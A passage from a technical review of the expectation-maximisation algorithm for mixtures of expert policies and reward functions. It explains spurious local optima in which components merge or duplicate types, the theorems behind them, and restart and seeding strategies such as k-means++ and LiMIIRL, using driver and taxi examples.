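The drop of 0.23 nats blocks EM, however large the gain beyond it. When the true centres are far apart, the correct fit scores about $-1/2$ on the same scale, so the poor fit is worse by roughly $(R^2-\ln 2)/3$. This gap is 1.1 nats per data point for $R=2$ and 8.1 for $R=5$, and it grows without limit as $R$ increases.

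The same construction works for any larger number of types. Jin and colleagues spread all but one of the true centres evenly between $-R$ and $R$ and put the last one far away. With ten types, there is a local maximum at which one component covers nine types and the other nine components share the tenth.

*On model-based clustering with entropic optimal transport* (Mena, 2026) extends the three-type example to two dimensions, with true centres at $(0,D)$, $(0,-D)$ and $(R,0)$. If $R is large enough, there is a poor optimum with one fitted centre near $(0,0)$ and two near $(R,0)$. This fit merges the first two types, even if they differ greatly vertically, because the third type is even further away horizontally. In a mixture of drivers, two types with opposite attitudes to tolls could merge in this way because a third type drives in a different part of the city.

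These examples settled an open question about whether more data would help. Chance clumps in a small sample can produce any number of local maxima. The best-likelihood solution is the correct one when data is unlimited, and Srebro (2007), in *Are There Local Maxima in the Infinite-Sample Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Estimation?*, asked whether the poor local maxima also disappear. According to Jin and colleagues, Srebro conjectured from experiments that they do for equally weighted spherical Gaussians. The three-Gaussian example refutes this conjecture, which would have meant that collecting more demonstrations eventually removes the problem, at least in this simple setting.

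### Which forms are possible

An example doesn't show that other poor optima look similar. Chen and Xi proved that they do, for equally weighted spherical Gaussians with the same known variance and unlimited data. If the true centres are far enough apart, each fitted component at a local optimum is in one of three positions:

- It is close to a single true centre, either alone or together with other components.
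- It is close to the mean of several true centres, which no other component covers.
- It has almost no responsibility for any data.

These arrangements don't overlap, so two components cannot jointly cover two types. If two fitted centres both sit midway between two true centres, moving them apart along the line joining the true centres raises the likelihood, as with the two taxi components that started almost identical.

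The separation condition is demanding. Let $K_*$ be the number of types, $K$ the number of components, $\Delta_{\min}$ the smallest distance between true centres and $\sigma$ the standard deviation within each type. The theorem has an adjustable parameter $\lambda$ and requires

$$\frac{\Delta_{\min}}{\sigma}\ge \frac{C K_*}{\lambda},\qquad 0<\lambda<\frac{1}{C K^3(K+K_*)},$$

where $C$ is a constant greater than one whose value Chen and Xi do not specify. When $K=K_*$, the required separation therefore grows at least as fast as the fifth power of the number of types. The theorem also limits how far fitted centres can be from their ideal positions, and a useful limit takes still more separation. For roughly evenly spaced types, Chen and Xi let the separation grow with the seventh power of $K$, which is already 2,187 for three types before the constant comes in. They say that they did not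 try to find the best power, so these figures tell us little about how much separation is really necessary.

Chen and Xi obtain a much sharper result for three evenly spaced Gaussians on a line. The true centres need to be only a constant number of standard deviations apart, and the fitted centres differ from their ideal positions by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the square of the separation. Besides the correct solution, there are only two possibilities. In both, one component covers two neighbouring types and a second covers the remaining type. The third component either duplicates the second or has almost no responsibility for any data. Chen and Xi leave open whether the version with an almost empty component occurs. They rule out fits in which one component covers the two outer types, or covers all three while the other components are a finite distance away.

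#### The wrong number of components

The general theorem does not require $K$ to equal the number of types. With two components and three evenly spaced types, every local optimum has one component between two neighbours and the other on the remaining type. By symmetry, merging either pair of neighbours gives the same likelihood, so Chen and Xi conclude that EM reaches a best fit from any start. The types merge because $K$ is smaller than the number of types, so a better start would not prevent it.

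Having one more component than there are types doesn't guarantee that each type gets its own. Chen and Xi illustrate a local optimum with five components and four types. One component lies between the first two types, three share the third type, and the last covers the fourth. Adding many more components makes this less likely, and some methods do so deliberately.

When $K$ equals the number of types, a component that covers two types leaves another component spare, and the spare one will be either a duplicate or almost empty. A duplicate is therefore a sign that some other component covers several types. This does not hold when $K$ is larger than the number of types. In the grid experiment by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, for example, three of the five components were duplicates, but both experts had been found.

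The number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of types and components. Ignoring almost empty components and the order in which components are numbered, there are 3 ways for three components to merge some of three types and duplicate others. With four of each there are 16 ways, and with five there are 80. Not all of these are local optima for a given set of true centres, but the counts give a rough idea of how many places EM could stop.

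#### The k-means version

Qian, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means*, proved a similar theorem for the k-means objective, the average squared distance from each data point to its nearest fitted centre. This objective is the limit of the suitably scaled Gaussian negative log-likelihood as the variance of the fitted components goes to zero. When the types are far enough apart, its local minima again consist of several centres near one type, single centres near the mean of several types, and centres with almost no data points assigned to them. The theorem covers Gaussian types and types spread evenly over non-overlapping balls. The paper also gives an example in which the types are too close together and a local minimum has a different structure.

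Their simplest poor minimum can be checked by hand. Three types are spread evenly over intervals of radius $r$ centred at −2, 0 and 2. The fitted centres are at $-2-r/2$, $-2+r/2$ and 1. Each is the mean of the points nearest to it, as long as the whole middle interval is nearer to 1 than to $-2+r/2$. The midpoint between those two centres is $-1/2+r/4$, and the middle interval begins at $-r$, so this holds when $r<0.4$. Moving the centres slightly then reassigns no points from the middle interval, and the fit is a local minimum.

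In this example, each of the two centres on the left takes half of the drivers of the same type and moves to the mean of its half. A researcher using hard EM could therefore find two slightly different policies, each with a clear list of drivers, even though all those drivers belong to one type.

### Why two types are different

In the typical poor optimum, one component covers two types of expert and two components duplicate each other on a third, so it needs at least three types. With only two types, the two components can coincide midway between them, but this is a saddle point rather than a local optimum.

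In *Global Analysis of Expectation Maximization for Mixtures of Two Gaussians*, Xu, Hsu and Maleki (2016) proved that, with unlimited data, EM finds the correct centres of two equally weighted Gaussians with the same known covariance unless the line joining the starting centres is exactly perpendicular to the line joining the true ones. In that case, both fitted centres go to the overall mean of the data. In one dimension, EM fails only when the two starting centres coincide.

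The proof tracks the angle between the line through the fitted centres and the line through the true centres. Unless the lines start out exactly perpendicular, this angle shrinks to zero at a geometric rate. The midpoint of the fitted centres then approaches the true midpoint, and the distance between the fitted centres approaches the true distance. The theorem doesn't require any minimum separation between the true centres. Xu and colleagues also show that EM on a large enough finite sample ends close to the correct solution.

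Similar results exist for some other models, including the opposite linear trends mentioned earlier. *Global convergence analysis of mixtures of Exponential densities* (2026) proves that EM converges to the true parameters for an equal mixture of two exponential distributions whose scales have a fixed ratio. That model has only one unknown scale, so it is much simpler than a mixture of two policies.

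#### Unequal weights

Even with two types, the result can fail when the weights are unequal and held fixed. In *Benefits of over-parameterization with EM* (Xu, Hsu and Maleki, 2018), the true centres are $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, and EM is given the exact mixture weights and estimates only $\theta^*$. Suppose the type at $\theta^*$ is slightly more common. If the component with the larger weight starts at $-\theta^*$ or beyond, EM can converge to a wrong estimate between $-\theta^*$ and 0. In a numerical calculation with $\theta^*=1$, this wrong solution exists until the larger weight reaches about 0.77.

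In the poor solution, the component with the larger weight is on the rarer type's side. Its responsibilities for data from the common type are too high, and this pulls its centre inwards. If the common type is only moderately more frequent, the pull is too weak to move the component to the common type's side.

When the types are far apart, the wrong fit has nearly correct centres but swaps the shares. With shares of 70% and 30%, a direct calculation gives a loss of about 0.34 nats per data point. The policies in such a fit could still be useful, but anyone using it to estimate group sizes would mistake the smaller group for the larger.

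Estimating the weights along with the centres keeps EM from getting stuck. Xu and colleagues prove that, starting from equal weights, EM then reaches a correct solution from any initial centres that are not exactly perpendicular to the true direction. When the true weights are unequal, the likelihood has no poor local maxima. Changing the weights improves the fit at the point where EM got stuck with fixed weights. A company that knows 70% of its customers want a cheap trip might therefore do better not to fix a component's weight at 0.7 before knowing which group that component will represent.

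### Three kinds of driver

A similar fit can occur for a simple driving policy. Suppose three equally common types of driver turn left with probabilities 0.40, 0.60 and 0.95, and each driver passes 100 junctions. The fit has three components, with mixture weights fixed at one third and left-turn probabilities of 0.50, 0.95 and 0.95. The first component covers the first two types, and the other two components both cover the third.

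Consider a driver with 60 left turns and 40 right turns. The log-odds in favour of one of the duplicates over the first component are

$$60\ln\frac{0.95}{0.50}+40\ln\frac{0.05}{0.50}=38.5-92.1=-53.6.$$

The odds are therefore about $e^{-54}$, or $5\times10^{-24}$. The right turns matter most, because each is a tenth as likely under a duplicate as under the first component. The table gives the same calculation for three drivers who behave exactly as expected for their type.

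| Left turns | Log-likelihood at 0.50 | Log-likelihood at 0.95 | Responsibility of the 0.50 component | Responsibility of each 0.95 component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −69.3 | −181.8 | almost 1 | about $e^{-112}$ |
| 60 | −69.3 | −122.9 | almost 1 | about $e^{-54}$ |
| 95 | −69.3 | −19.9 | about $e^{-50}$ | 0.5 |

The number of left turns varies around 60 among drivers of the second type. About one in 9,000 of them makes 78 or more and would be assigned mostly to the duplicates. Averaged over the whole type, the duplicates have a joint responsibility of roughly one in 12,000, which is vastly more than $e^{-54}$ but still far too little to pull a duplicate down to 0.60.

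The local maximum differs from these round numbers by a few thousandths. We can use the boundary argument from the three Gaussians to confirm that a maximum exists nearby. If one duplicate moves from 0.95 to 0.85 and the other two components are set to their best values, the average log-likelihood falls by about 0.15 nats per driver. The likelihood rises above its original level only when the duplicate is much closer to the drivers it could help explain.

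#### How much likelihood the fit loses

Replacing the correct policy with 0.50 costs a driver of the first type, on average,

$$100\left(0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5}\right)=2.01\text{ nats}.$$

The second type loses the same amount by symmetry. In the correct fit, the components at 0.40 and 0.60 also give each other's drivers a little probability, which brings the loss to 2.07 nats. The third type gains $\ln 2=0.69$ nats because two components, each with a third of the weight, cover it. The average loss is $(2.07+2.07-0.69)/3$, or about 1.15 nats per driver. For 300 drivers that is more than 340 nats, so comparing likelihoods would easily identify the correct fit if another run had found it.

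The Gaussian formula gives almost the same answer. Each merged type averages ten more or ten fewer left turns than the component that covers it, and a policy of 0.50 has a standard deviation of five turns, so $R=2$ and the predicted loss is 1.1 nats.

If EM also estimates the mixture weights, the first component gets a weight of two thirds and the duplicates share the other third. The loss falls to about 0.9 nats per driver. The fit could then escape this solution without the likelihood ever falling if one duplicate transferred all its weight to the other, moved to 0.60 while its weight was zero, and then regained weight. EM does not do this because it leaves the weights of identical components unchanged. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues that updated both weights and centres, five components failed to recover five well-separated Gaussians, and one fitted centre remained between two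 true ones.

#### How the merged policy behaves

The component at 0.50 does not describe any of the drivers well. Of the drives simulated from it, 73% have between 45 and 55 left turns, whereas only 18% of real drivers of the first two types fall in that range. A system that used it to assist drivers would suggest left turns too often to the first type and too rarely to the second.

However, comparing average behaviour with the data cannot reveal a merger, because the overall averages are still correct. The merged component accounts for two thirds of the drivers and the duplicates for one third, which gives a left-turn rate of $\tfrac23\times0.50+\tfrac13\times0.95=0.65$, the same as the average over the three true types. The responsibilities for each driver sum to one, so when every driver passes the same number of junctions, the M-step preserves the overall rate. Chen and Xi prove the matching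 result for Gaussians, that the responsibility-weighted mean of the fitted centres equals the mean of the true centres at every stationary point.

The spread between drivers does reveal the merge. Among the drivers assigned to the merged component, the variance of the left-turn count is 124, about five times the 25 that a single policy of 0.50 would produce. If the types are known to be equally common, the average responsibilities also suggest a merge, because they are about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17 instead of one third each.

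Hard EM would divide the third type by chance differences between its drivers. Those with at most four right turns would go to one component and the rest to the other, and the refitted policies would turn left with probability 0.970 and 0.935. The assignments would then stay the same in the next round, and the output would falsely suggest two careful subtypes.

### From Gaussians to policies and rewards

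The driver example is a calculation for one mixture, and no theorem extends it to policies in general. The table separates proven results from extrapolations.

| Statement | Where it is proved | Status for policies and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A merged and duplicated fit can be a local optimum with unlimited data | Three or more equally weighted Gaussians, one of them far away | Confirmed numerically in the driver example, otherwise extrapolated |
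| All poor optima have this form | Well-separated Gaussians of equal weight, and k-means | Extrapolated |
| With two equally common types, EM succeeds from almost any start | Gaussians with the same known covariance, and a few other simple models | Extrapolated |
| A merged component lies at the mean of its types | Approximately, for well-separated Gaussians | True only in a modified sense |

Chen and Xi leave open whether the structure holds in other mixture models. Some evidence suggests that it holds outside the theorem's conditions. Mena fitted Gaussian mixtures to the positions and colours of roundworm neurons in microscope images, with more than 20 cells in an image. The cells had different shapes, which the theorem does not allow, but EM's main failure was still to merge two neighbouring cells into one component. Qian and colleagues also point to experiments with other latent-variable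 models, in which poor solutions often contained duplicated or nearly unused components.

When a policy is a table of action probabilities, the merged component averages the types' probabilities at each state, weighted by how often each type visits that state. On a road that only one type uses, it matches that type exactly. A merged policy can therefore look sensible on most of the map and go wrong mainly at the junctions where the types take different roads.

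A merged reward function fits the average behaviour of the merged groups, which is not the same as averaging their rewards. A maximum-entropy component matches the average features of the trips assigned to it. If half the drivers accept tolls to save time and the other half take longer routes to avoid them, the fitted reward produces trips with the average toll and the average length, even if no driver makes that compromise. If two equally large groups of annotators prefer one output to another with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a Bradley–Terry component that merges them gives a probability of 0.5. The reward difference is then zero, so the annotators appear to be indifferent between the outputs.

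Neural components can also fail in a way that the sharper three-Gaussian theorem rules out. The "rich gets richer" runs of Shen and colleagues resemble a Gaussian fit in which one component covers every type while the others are far from the data. Chen and Xi show that such a fit is a local optimum only in the limit as the distant centres move infinitely far away. At large finite distances, it lies in a nearly flat region, where training can seem to have finished.

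## How often random starts fail, and what restarts can buy

How often EM ends at one of these poor fits depends on where it starts. Most programs choose the starting point at random, but in different ways, and the differences matter for a mixture of policies or rewards.

### Random parameters, responsibilities and demonstrations

A program can draw every component's parameters at random, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did with reward weights. Although these parameters are unrelated to the experts, long trajectories still push the first responsibilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose a trip passes 100 different junctions, and each of two components assigns the driver's choice at each junction a random probability between 0 and 1. The difference between their log-likelihoods has a standard deviation of about 14, and for five trips in six the odds in favour of one component exceed 20 to 1. EM therefore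 starts from a confident grouping that is due to chance. If most trips use the same roads, nearly all of them can be assigned to one component. Random reward weights are less arbitrary, because planning turns any reward into coherent behaviour, but that behaviour may not resemble any expert's. Newly initialised neural policies usually give all actions similar probabilities, so the components start almost identical.

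Another option is to draw the responsibilities at random and begin with an M-step. *ContaminatedMixt* (2016), which describes a software package for mixtures, offers two versions. One assigns each item to a single random component, and the other draws K random numbers per item and rescales them to sum to one. Either way, each component is fitted to a random cross-section of all the types, so it starts close to the best single policy. In the earlier example, the three types of driver turn left at 40%, 60% and 95% of junctions. Splitting 300 of these drivers at random into three groups of 100 gives each group a left-turn rate of about 65%, give or take two percentage points. With 100 junctions per driver, those small differences are enough for EM to start separating the components. If two components start at 63% and 67%, the odds are already about 200 to 1 that a driver with 95 left turns belongs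 to the higher one. But chance then decides which types share a component, as it does with any tiny initial difference.

The program can also fit each component to one randomly chosen demonstration. *MMM* (2025), which clusters sequences of repeated measurements, does this by using K observed sequences as the starting means. The components then start as far apart as the experts. But one demonstration is very little data for a policy. A table of action probabilities fitted to one trip gives zero probability to every action the driver didn't take, so most other trips are impossible under all K components and their responsibilities are undefined. Adding a small count to every action fixes this. Fitting rewards to one trip causes a similar problem, because an infinitely strong dislike of tolls best explains a trip that avoids them all. A penalty on large weights keeps the estimate finite.

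For k-means, it makes a large difference whether the algorithm starts from random groups or places its initial centres at random data points. Sieranoja (2020), in *Clustering with kNN graph and k-means*, reports 5,000 runs on each of 11 artificial datasets with between 8 and 100 clusters. Random groups left an average of 12.4 clusters without a centre of their own, compared with 4.5 for random data points. Random groups did better on two datasets with overlapping clusters, but never found the correct solution on eight of the eleven.

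### The chance of one seed per type

Suppose there are K equally common types, so far apart that EM succeeds only if each component starts at a demonstration from a different type. The K starting demonstrations, or seeds, can fall among the types in $K^K$ equally likely ways, and $K!$ of these give every type one seed. The chance of a good start is therefore $p=K!/K^K$. A 95% chance of at least one good start requires $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$ runs.

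| Number of types | Chance of a good start | Average runs until the first good start | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 4.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 26 | 77 |
| 10 | 0.036% | 2,756 | about 8,300 |

For large K, $p$ is close to $\sqrt{2\pi K}\,e^{-K}$, so each additional type multiplies the number of runs by nearly 2.7.

Unequal shares lower the chance that a random start draws one demonstration from each type. This chance is $K!$ times the product of the shares, or 8.4% for three types with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. A 95% chance of at least one such start then takes 35 runs, instead of 12 with equal shares, mainly because 73% of starts include no demonstration from the rarest type. One of Sieranoja's datasets has three clusters of 2,000 points and five of 100. Only about one start in 8,430 puts the necessary five seeds in the small clusters, and k-means from random data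 points never succeeded on this dataset.

### A family of mixtures that defeats random starts

Jin and colleagues proved that, for some mixtures, the number of restarts needed grows exponentially with the number of components, K. They assumed unlimited data and started EM from K random data points. Their Theorem 2 covers any $K\ge3$ and any likelihood gap, however large. For each such pair, there is a well-separated mixture of K equally weighted Gaussians on which, with probability at least $1-e^{-cK}$, every iteration of EM stays at least that gap below the best likelihood. The constant $c>0$ does not depend on K or the gap.

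They build the mixture from groups within groups. With four types, the true centres are at $-1.01R$, $-0.99R$, $0.99R$ and $1.01R$, so there are two distant pairs, and the centres within each pair are 100 times closer together than the pairs are. With eight types, each of these centres becomes a pair with a spacing another 100 times smaller. In general, for $K=2^m$ types the centres are at

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\epsilon_i\,\frac{R}{100^{\,i-1}},\qquad \epsilon_i=\pm1,$$

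and $R$ is large enough to keep even the closest centres many standard deviations apart. For other values of K, Jin and colleagues remove some of the centres and keep the two sides balanced.

Each seed falls in the left or right half with equal probability. If both halves get at least one seed, the number of fitted centres in each half never changes, as described earlier. EM can then succeed only if each half gets exactly $K/2$ seeds. The proof does not rule out success when all the seeds fall in one half, so it counts those starts as good too.

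An even split is not especially rare. With 32 types its probability is 14%, and it falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. But the same condition applies again within each half, each quarter and so on. If $q_K$ is the probability of a start that could succeed, then, ignoring the tiny chance that a seed falls unusually far from its true centre,

$$q_K\le\frac{2}{2^K}+\binom{K}{K/2}\frac{1}{2^K}\,q_{K/2}^2,\qquad q_1=1.$$

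The first term covers the starts with every seed in one half. The second is the probability of an even split times the probability that both halves are good, hence the square. Starting from 100% at $K=2$, the probability is at most 50% for four types, 7.6% for eight, 0.12% for sixteen and about one in five million for 32. Each doubling of $K$ squares the previous probability and shrinks it further, which leads to the bound $e^{-cK}$. The bound is 100% for two types because EM can separate a pair even if both seeds come from the same type, in line with the results for two Gaussians.

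Theorem 3 gives the same bound for the gradient form of EM with a step size between 0 and 1. If full EM keeps a centre within its group, the shorter gradient step does too, so smaller steps don't help EM escape a bad start.

This worst-case result proves that such mixtures exist, but it gives no failure rate for an ordinary dataset. With four types, the proof takes $R$ to be at least five million, and even the closest centres are more than 50,000 standard deviations apart, compared with about four for the 40% and 60% types in the driver example. Still, the theorem rules out any general guarantee that a moderate number of random restarts is enough, even for equally common types with plenty of data.

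### Why overlap can make the search easier

On less extreme data, the seeding calculation can greatly underestimate how often random starts succeed. Four of Sieranoja's datasets have 15 clusters each, so the chance that random seeding puts one seed in every cluster is about three in a million. K-means started from random data points succeeded in 3% of runs on the dataset with the least overlap and in 26% on the one with the most. It never succeeded in 5,000 runs on a dataset with 16 clearly separated clusters.

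Overlap helps because the data between two clusters can pull a spare centre from one to the other. In the poor fit to the three kinds of driver, the two duplicates at 0.95 had almost no responsibility for the 60% drivers. With ten junctions per driver instead of 100, their joint responsibility for those drivers is 17%, and a single refit lowers both duplicates to 0.93. A small difference between them can then grow until one moves towards the 60% drivers. As before, though, shorter trajectories make the assignments less reliable.

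Shireman, Steinley and Brusco (2015), in *Examining the effect of initialization strategies*, fitted Gaussian mixtures to 729 simulated datasets with two, four or six clusters. They ran EM from 100 random groupings of each dataset. The best run matched the best score found by any of five starting methods on 56% of the datasets with well-separated clusters, but on only 25% of those with close clusters. These results conflict with Sieranoja's, probably because the two studies measure different things. Sieranoja counted a run as correct if every cluster had a centre, whereas Shireman and colleagues required an exact match with the best score. When clusters overlap, many solutions have nearly the same score, so EM can place a centre in every cluster and still miss the best solution.

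### Short runs followed by a long one

The simplest scheme runs EM to convergence from several random starts and keeps the fit with the highest likelihood. *Model-based clustering using a new mixture of circular regressions* (2026) used 10 starts for simulated data and 50 for real data. Another scheme reduces computation by running EM for a few iterations from each start, then continuing only the most promising run to convergence. *Strategies for Getting the Highest Likelihood in Mixture Models* introduced this method and recommended it after tests on Gaussian mixtures. It often did better than a simple random start, although no strategy was always best.

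The method is still in use. *Robust model-based clustering via mixtures of multivariate pseudo-Voigt distributions* (2026) runs five iterations from each of ten random starts and continues the best. *A Hybrid Mixture of t-Factor Analyzers for Clustering High-dimensional Data* (2025) continues several of the best short runs, along with one start from k-means in case all the random ones are poor. *Improved initialisation of model-based clustering using Gaussian hierarchical partitions* (2015) describes a version by Maitra that compares the likelihoods of the starting points without running EM.

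With three equally common types, 12 full runs of 50 iterations take 600 iterations in total. Running each start for five iterations, then continuing only the best one for another 45, takes 105. Short runs reduce the iterations per attempt but don't make a good start more likely. With ten types, 8,300 short runs still take 41,500 iterations.

The scheme also relies on five iterations being enough to identify the best start. That is reasonable if the components begin at different demonstrations, because a component that covers two distant types fits badly from the beginning. It is riskier if the components begin almost identical. In the taxi example, the difference between two components grew by a factor of 2.3 per iteration, so an initial difference of 0.001 is only about 0.06 after five iterations. A start that would eventually reach the best fit may still look like a single policy, and the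 program may discard it.

In the main simulation by Shireman and colleagues, choosing each start from several short runs of ten iterations matched the best known score on 55% of datasets, compared with 40% for plain random groupings. Both methods had 100 starts, but not equal computing time. Preparing a start could take up to 20 seconds with short runs, and less than a hundredth of a second with a random grouping, so plain restarts might have caught up if given the same time. In a second simulation, with two clusters and 20 short runs per start, both methods reached the best known score on 46% of datasets.

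*Sublinear Variational Optimization of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025), a more recent study of very large mixtures, also found that no starting method was always best. More careful methods improved the likelihood of test data in some cases but not in others.

### How many restarts are enough

Published recommendations range from a handful of restarts to more than a thousand. In *Poisson hurdle model-based method for clustering microbiome features*, five starts gave much better results than one, while ten added little. In *A fast likelihood solution to the genetic clustering problem*, 50 random groupings did about as well as starts from standard clustering methods. Shireman and colleagues, citing earlier work, suggest that some kinds of data need more than 1,000 starts. In the seeding calculation, the number of starts needed depends heavily on the number of types, their shares and their separation,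 which could explain this range. The number that worked on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how many another dataset needs.

Some programs check whether more than one start reaches the best likelihood. In *Random Starts*, a discussion on the forum of the statistics program Mplus, Lee (2007) describes a four-class model whose best likelihood did not recur even with 500 starts. Bengt Muthén replied with advice to add more starts until it did. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* used 100 initial starts and 20 final runs, and left out eight simulated datasets on which the best likelihood did not recur.

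It is a useful warning when the best solution does not recur across starts, but a poor optimum can recur too. Suppose 10% of starts lead to the same poor optimum and only 0.1% lead to the correct solution. In 50 runs, the poor optimum has a 97% chance of appearing at least twice, while the correct solution has a 5% chance of appearing at all. The test therefore favours solutions with large basins of attraction. The test can also be too strict. Shireman and colleagues fitted three classes to yes-or-no answers about drinking from 11,782 women, with 1,000 starts per method. Nearly every random start ended with a slightly different score, yet the best fits from random groupings and from short runs divided the women into identical classes.

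### The cost for policies and rewards

For a table of action probabilities, the M-step only counts actions, so thousands of restarts are practical. Fitting rewards takes much more computation. Suppose EM takes 30 iterations, each component needs 50 gradient steps per M-step, and each gradient step takes one second of planning. With five components, one run takes 7,500 seconds, or about two hours, and 77 runs take almost a week. With ten components, 8,300 runs take nearly four years. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

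Screening can take much less computation if each component starts from a single demonstration. With 300 demonstrations, a program can fit a policy or reward to each one and record the log-likelihood of every demonstration under every fit. It can then score any set of K seeds from the recorded values, so comparing 8,300 starts requires no planning or training beyond the 300 small fits. The score should exclude the seed demonstrations, since each fit matches its own demonstration unusually well. Starts with random responsibilities don't allow this shortcut because each one needs K new fits.

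The program can also restart only part of the mixture. *Model based clustering of multinomial count data* (2022) describes a "shake" that changes the responsibilities only for the items assigned to two of the components, runs a few iterations of EM, and keeps the best of several attempts. If one of these components covers two types and the other duplicates a third component, the shake may leave them with one of the two types each, while the third component keeps its own type. With ten components, the first refit after a shake fits two components instead of ten, but the program may need many attempts to pick a useful pair.

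Short runs are less reliable for screening starts when the policies are neural networks. After a few gradient steps, a run with a worse grouping may have a better likelihood because its networks happened to learn faster. Giving every run the same initial network weights and order of training batches removes some of this variation, as long as the responsibilities or seed demonstrations make the components differ.

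### What choosing the best likelihood assumes

Keeping the run with the best likelihood makes sense if all the runs use the same data, K, kind of component and penalties on large weights, and have converged equally far. Even then, this selects only the best fit among those found, and runs with similar likelihoods can differ in recovery.

The rule also assumes that the model describes how the experts differ. If weather affects the drivers' choices but is not part of the state, the components of the best fit may separate wet days from dry ones, with several types of driver mixed in each. A run that separates the types could have a lower likelihood, in which case more restarts would make the rule more likely to choose the wrong grouping.

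The rule can fail altogether when components are very flexible. Jin and colleagues point out that a Gaussian mixture with adjustable variances has solutions of infinite likelihood, in which a component is centred on a single data point and its variance shrinks to zero. The same can happen to a neural steering policy that learns the variance of its actions, since it can memorise one drive and predict every recorded angle almost exactly. With discrete actions the likelihood cannot become infinite, but a component can still memorise a few trajectories. Each restart is another chance to find such a fit. A lower limit on the variance rules out infinite likelihoods, and comparing the runs on complete demonstrations held back from training helps to reveal memorisation. If the program splits a single drive between training and test data, some of the driver's habits appear in both, which makes the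 test too easy.

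## Starting from clusters of demonstrations

When every restart takes hours of planning, it makes sense to do the trial and error with a faster method. An ordinary clustering algorithm can group the demonstrations in seconds, without planning, and each component can then start from one group. Snoswell and colleagues proposed this initialisation for inverse reinforcement learning and called it LiMIIRL, short for Lightweight Multiple-Intent IRL.

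The algorithm first reduces each trajectory to a single list of numbers, its discounted feature totals:

$$\phi(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{\,t-1}\phi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below one. For a taxi trip, the totals might be the kilometres on each type of road. The rest of the procedure has three steps:

1. Cluster the totals into K groups $C_1,\dots,C_K$.
2. Set each mixture weight to its group's share of the demonstrations, and fit one component to each group.
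3. Run EM from there as usual.

For maximum-entropy components, the totals contain everything EM uses to assign a demonstration. If all trips share a starting point and destination, the log-odds between components $k$ and $j$ are

$$\log\frac{u_{ik}}{u_{ij}}=(\theta_k-\theta_j)^\top\phi(\tau_i)+\log\frac{\rho_k\,Z(\theta_j)}{\rho_j\,Z(\theta_k)}.$$

Two trips with the same totals therefore get the same responsibilities, even if they take the roads in a different order. The boundary between two components is a straight line (or a plane) in the space of totals, as it is between two k-means clusters. Policies with their own parameters can depend on details that the totals leave out, so the clustering is only a rough guide for them.

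### K-means and spread-out seeds

K-means suits the earlier example of drivers who turn left at 40%, 60% or 95% of 100 junctions. With centres at 40, 60 and 95 left turns, it assigns about 98% of the first two types and nearly all of the third to the right group. But it can also stop at the same merged fit as EM, with one centre near 50 shared by the first two types and the other two centres splitting the 95% drivers.

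A program can run k-means hundreds of times in the time one reward fit takes. It can also tell the merged grouping from the correct one by the average squared distance, which is about 83 for the merged grouping and 17.6 for the correct one.

K-means++, which Arthur and Vassilvitskii introduced in 2007, reduces the number of attempts needed by choosing better seeds. It picks the first seed uniformly at random from the data, then picks each further seed with probability proportional to a point's squared distance from its nearest existing seed. In the driver example, this raises the chance of one seed per type from 22% to roughly 86%. Two attempts then give about a 98% chance of at least one good start, while uniform seeding needs about 16 attempts to reach the same chance.

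*The Approximation Ratio of k-means++ Is 2 ln k + O(1)* (Reddy, 2026) bounds how badly k-means++ seeding can do on average. The measure is the expected sum of squared distances from the points to their nearest seeds, before any refinement, divided by the lowest possible sum for $K$ centres. In the worst case, this ratio lies between $2H_{K-1}+2$ and $2H_{K-2}+5$, where $H_j=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1j$. For ten clusters that is between 7.7 and 10.4, and for three the exact worst case is 5.78. Uniform seeding has no such limit, because it can miss a group no matter how far away the group is.

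The bound applies to squared distances and doesn't guarantee that a method recovers the correct clusters. The merged grouping of the drivers has a total squared distance nearly five times that of the correct grouping, so a method that returned the merged grouping every time would still satisfy the bound for three clusters.

The version of k-means++ in scikit-learn, a Python library, draws several candidates for each seed and keeps the one that lowers the k-means objective most. *A Nearly Tight Analysis of Greedy k-means++* (Grunau, Özüdoğru and colleagues, 2022) proves that this greedy rule has a weaker worst-case guarantee than the plain rule, with a bound that grows with the cube of $\log K$. *Improved seeding strategies for k-means and k-GMM* (Carrière and Cazals, 2025) reports that the greedy rule usually does better in practice. It also finds only a mild correlation between the objective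 at the seeds and the final objective after k-means, so small differences between seeding rules may not matter much.

Squared distances depend on units, so measuring one road type in metres and the others in kilometres means that road type determines the clusters. They also favour outliers. A trip ten times as far from the seeds as another is 100 times as likely to become the next seed, even if a faulty GPS receiver caused the difference. One remedy, which Carrière and Cazals attribute to earlier work on seeding Gaussian mixtures, is to mix the distance rule with a uniform draw.

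### Gaussian clusters

A Gaussian mixture gives each trip a probability of belonging to each cluster and estimates each cluster's spread and share of the trips, so it can fit long, narrow or unequal clusters that k-means would split wrongly. However, EM has to fit this mixture too, and it needs starting values. The usual methods partition the data, often with k-means, and start EM from the mean, covariance and share of each part.

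Estimating covariances takes a lot of data, because with 24 features a full covariance matrix has 300 separate entries per cluster. Carrière and Cazals note that round starting components often work better than stretched ones, even if the final clusters are stretched. *Adaptive Seeding for Gaussian Mixture Models* (2013) adds that starts from randomly drawn means work best for round, well-separated clusters.

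One way to choose seeds is by the likelihood of the resulting mixture, which is what EM maximises. Carrière and Cazals tested this on 1,800 simulated datasets, half of which had 10% of their points scattered at random. The method was among the best on the clean data but was very sensitive to the scattered points. The simpler distance rule may therefore be a better choice for a log of demonstrations with some broken recordings.

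### The two LiMIIRL starts

Snoswell and colleagues fit the starting rewards in one of two ways. The maximum-likelihood start runs ordinary single-expert IRL on each group, which is an M-step with every demonstration assigned to its cluster. The mean start skips the fitting and sets the reward weights equal to the group's average features:

$$\theta_k=\Phi_k=\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{\tau\in C_k}\phi(\tau).$$

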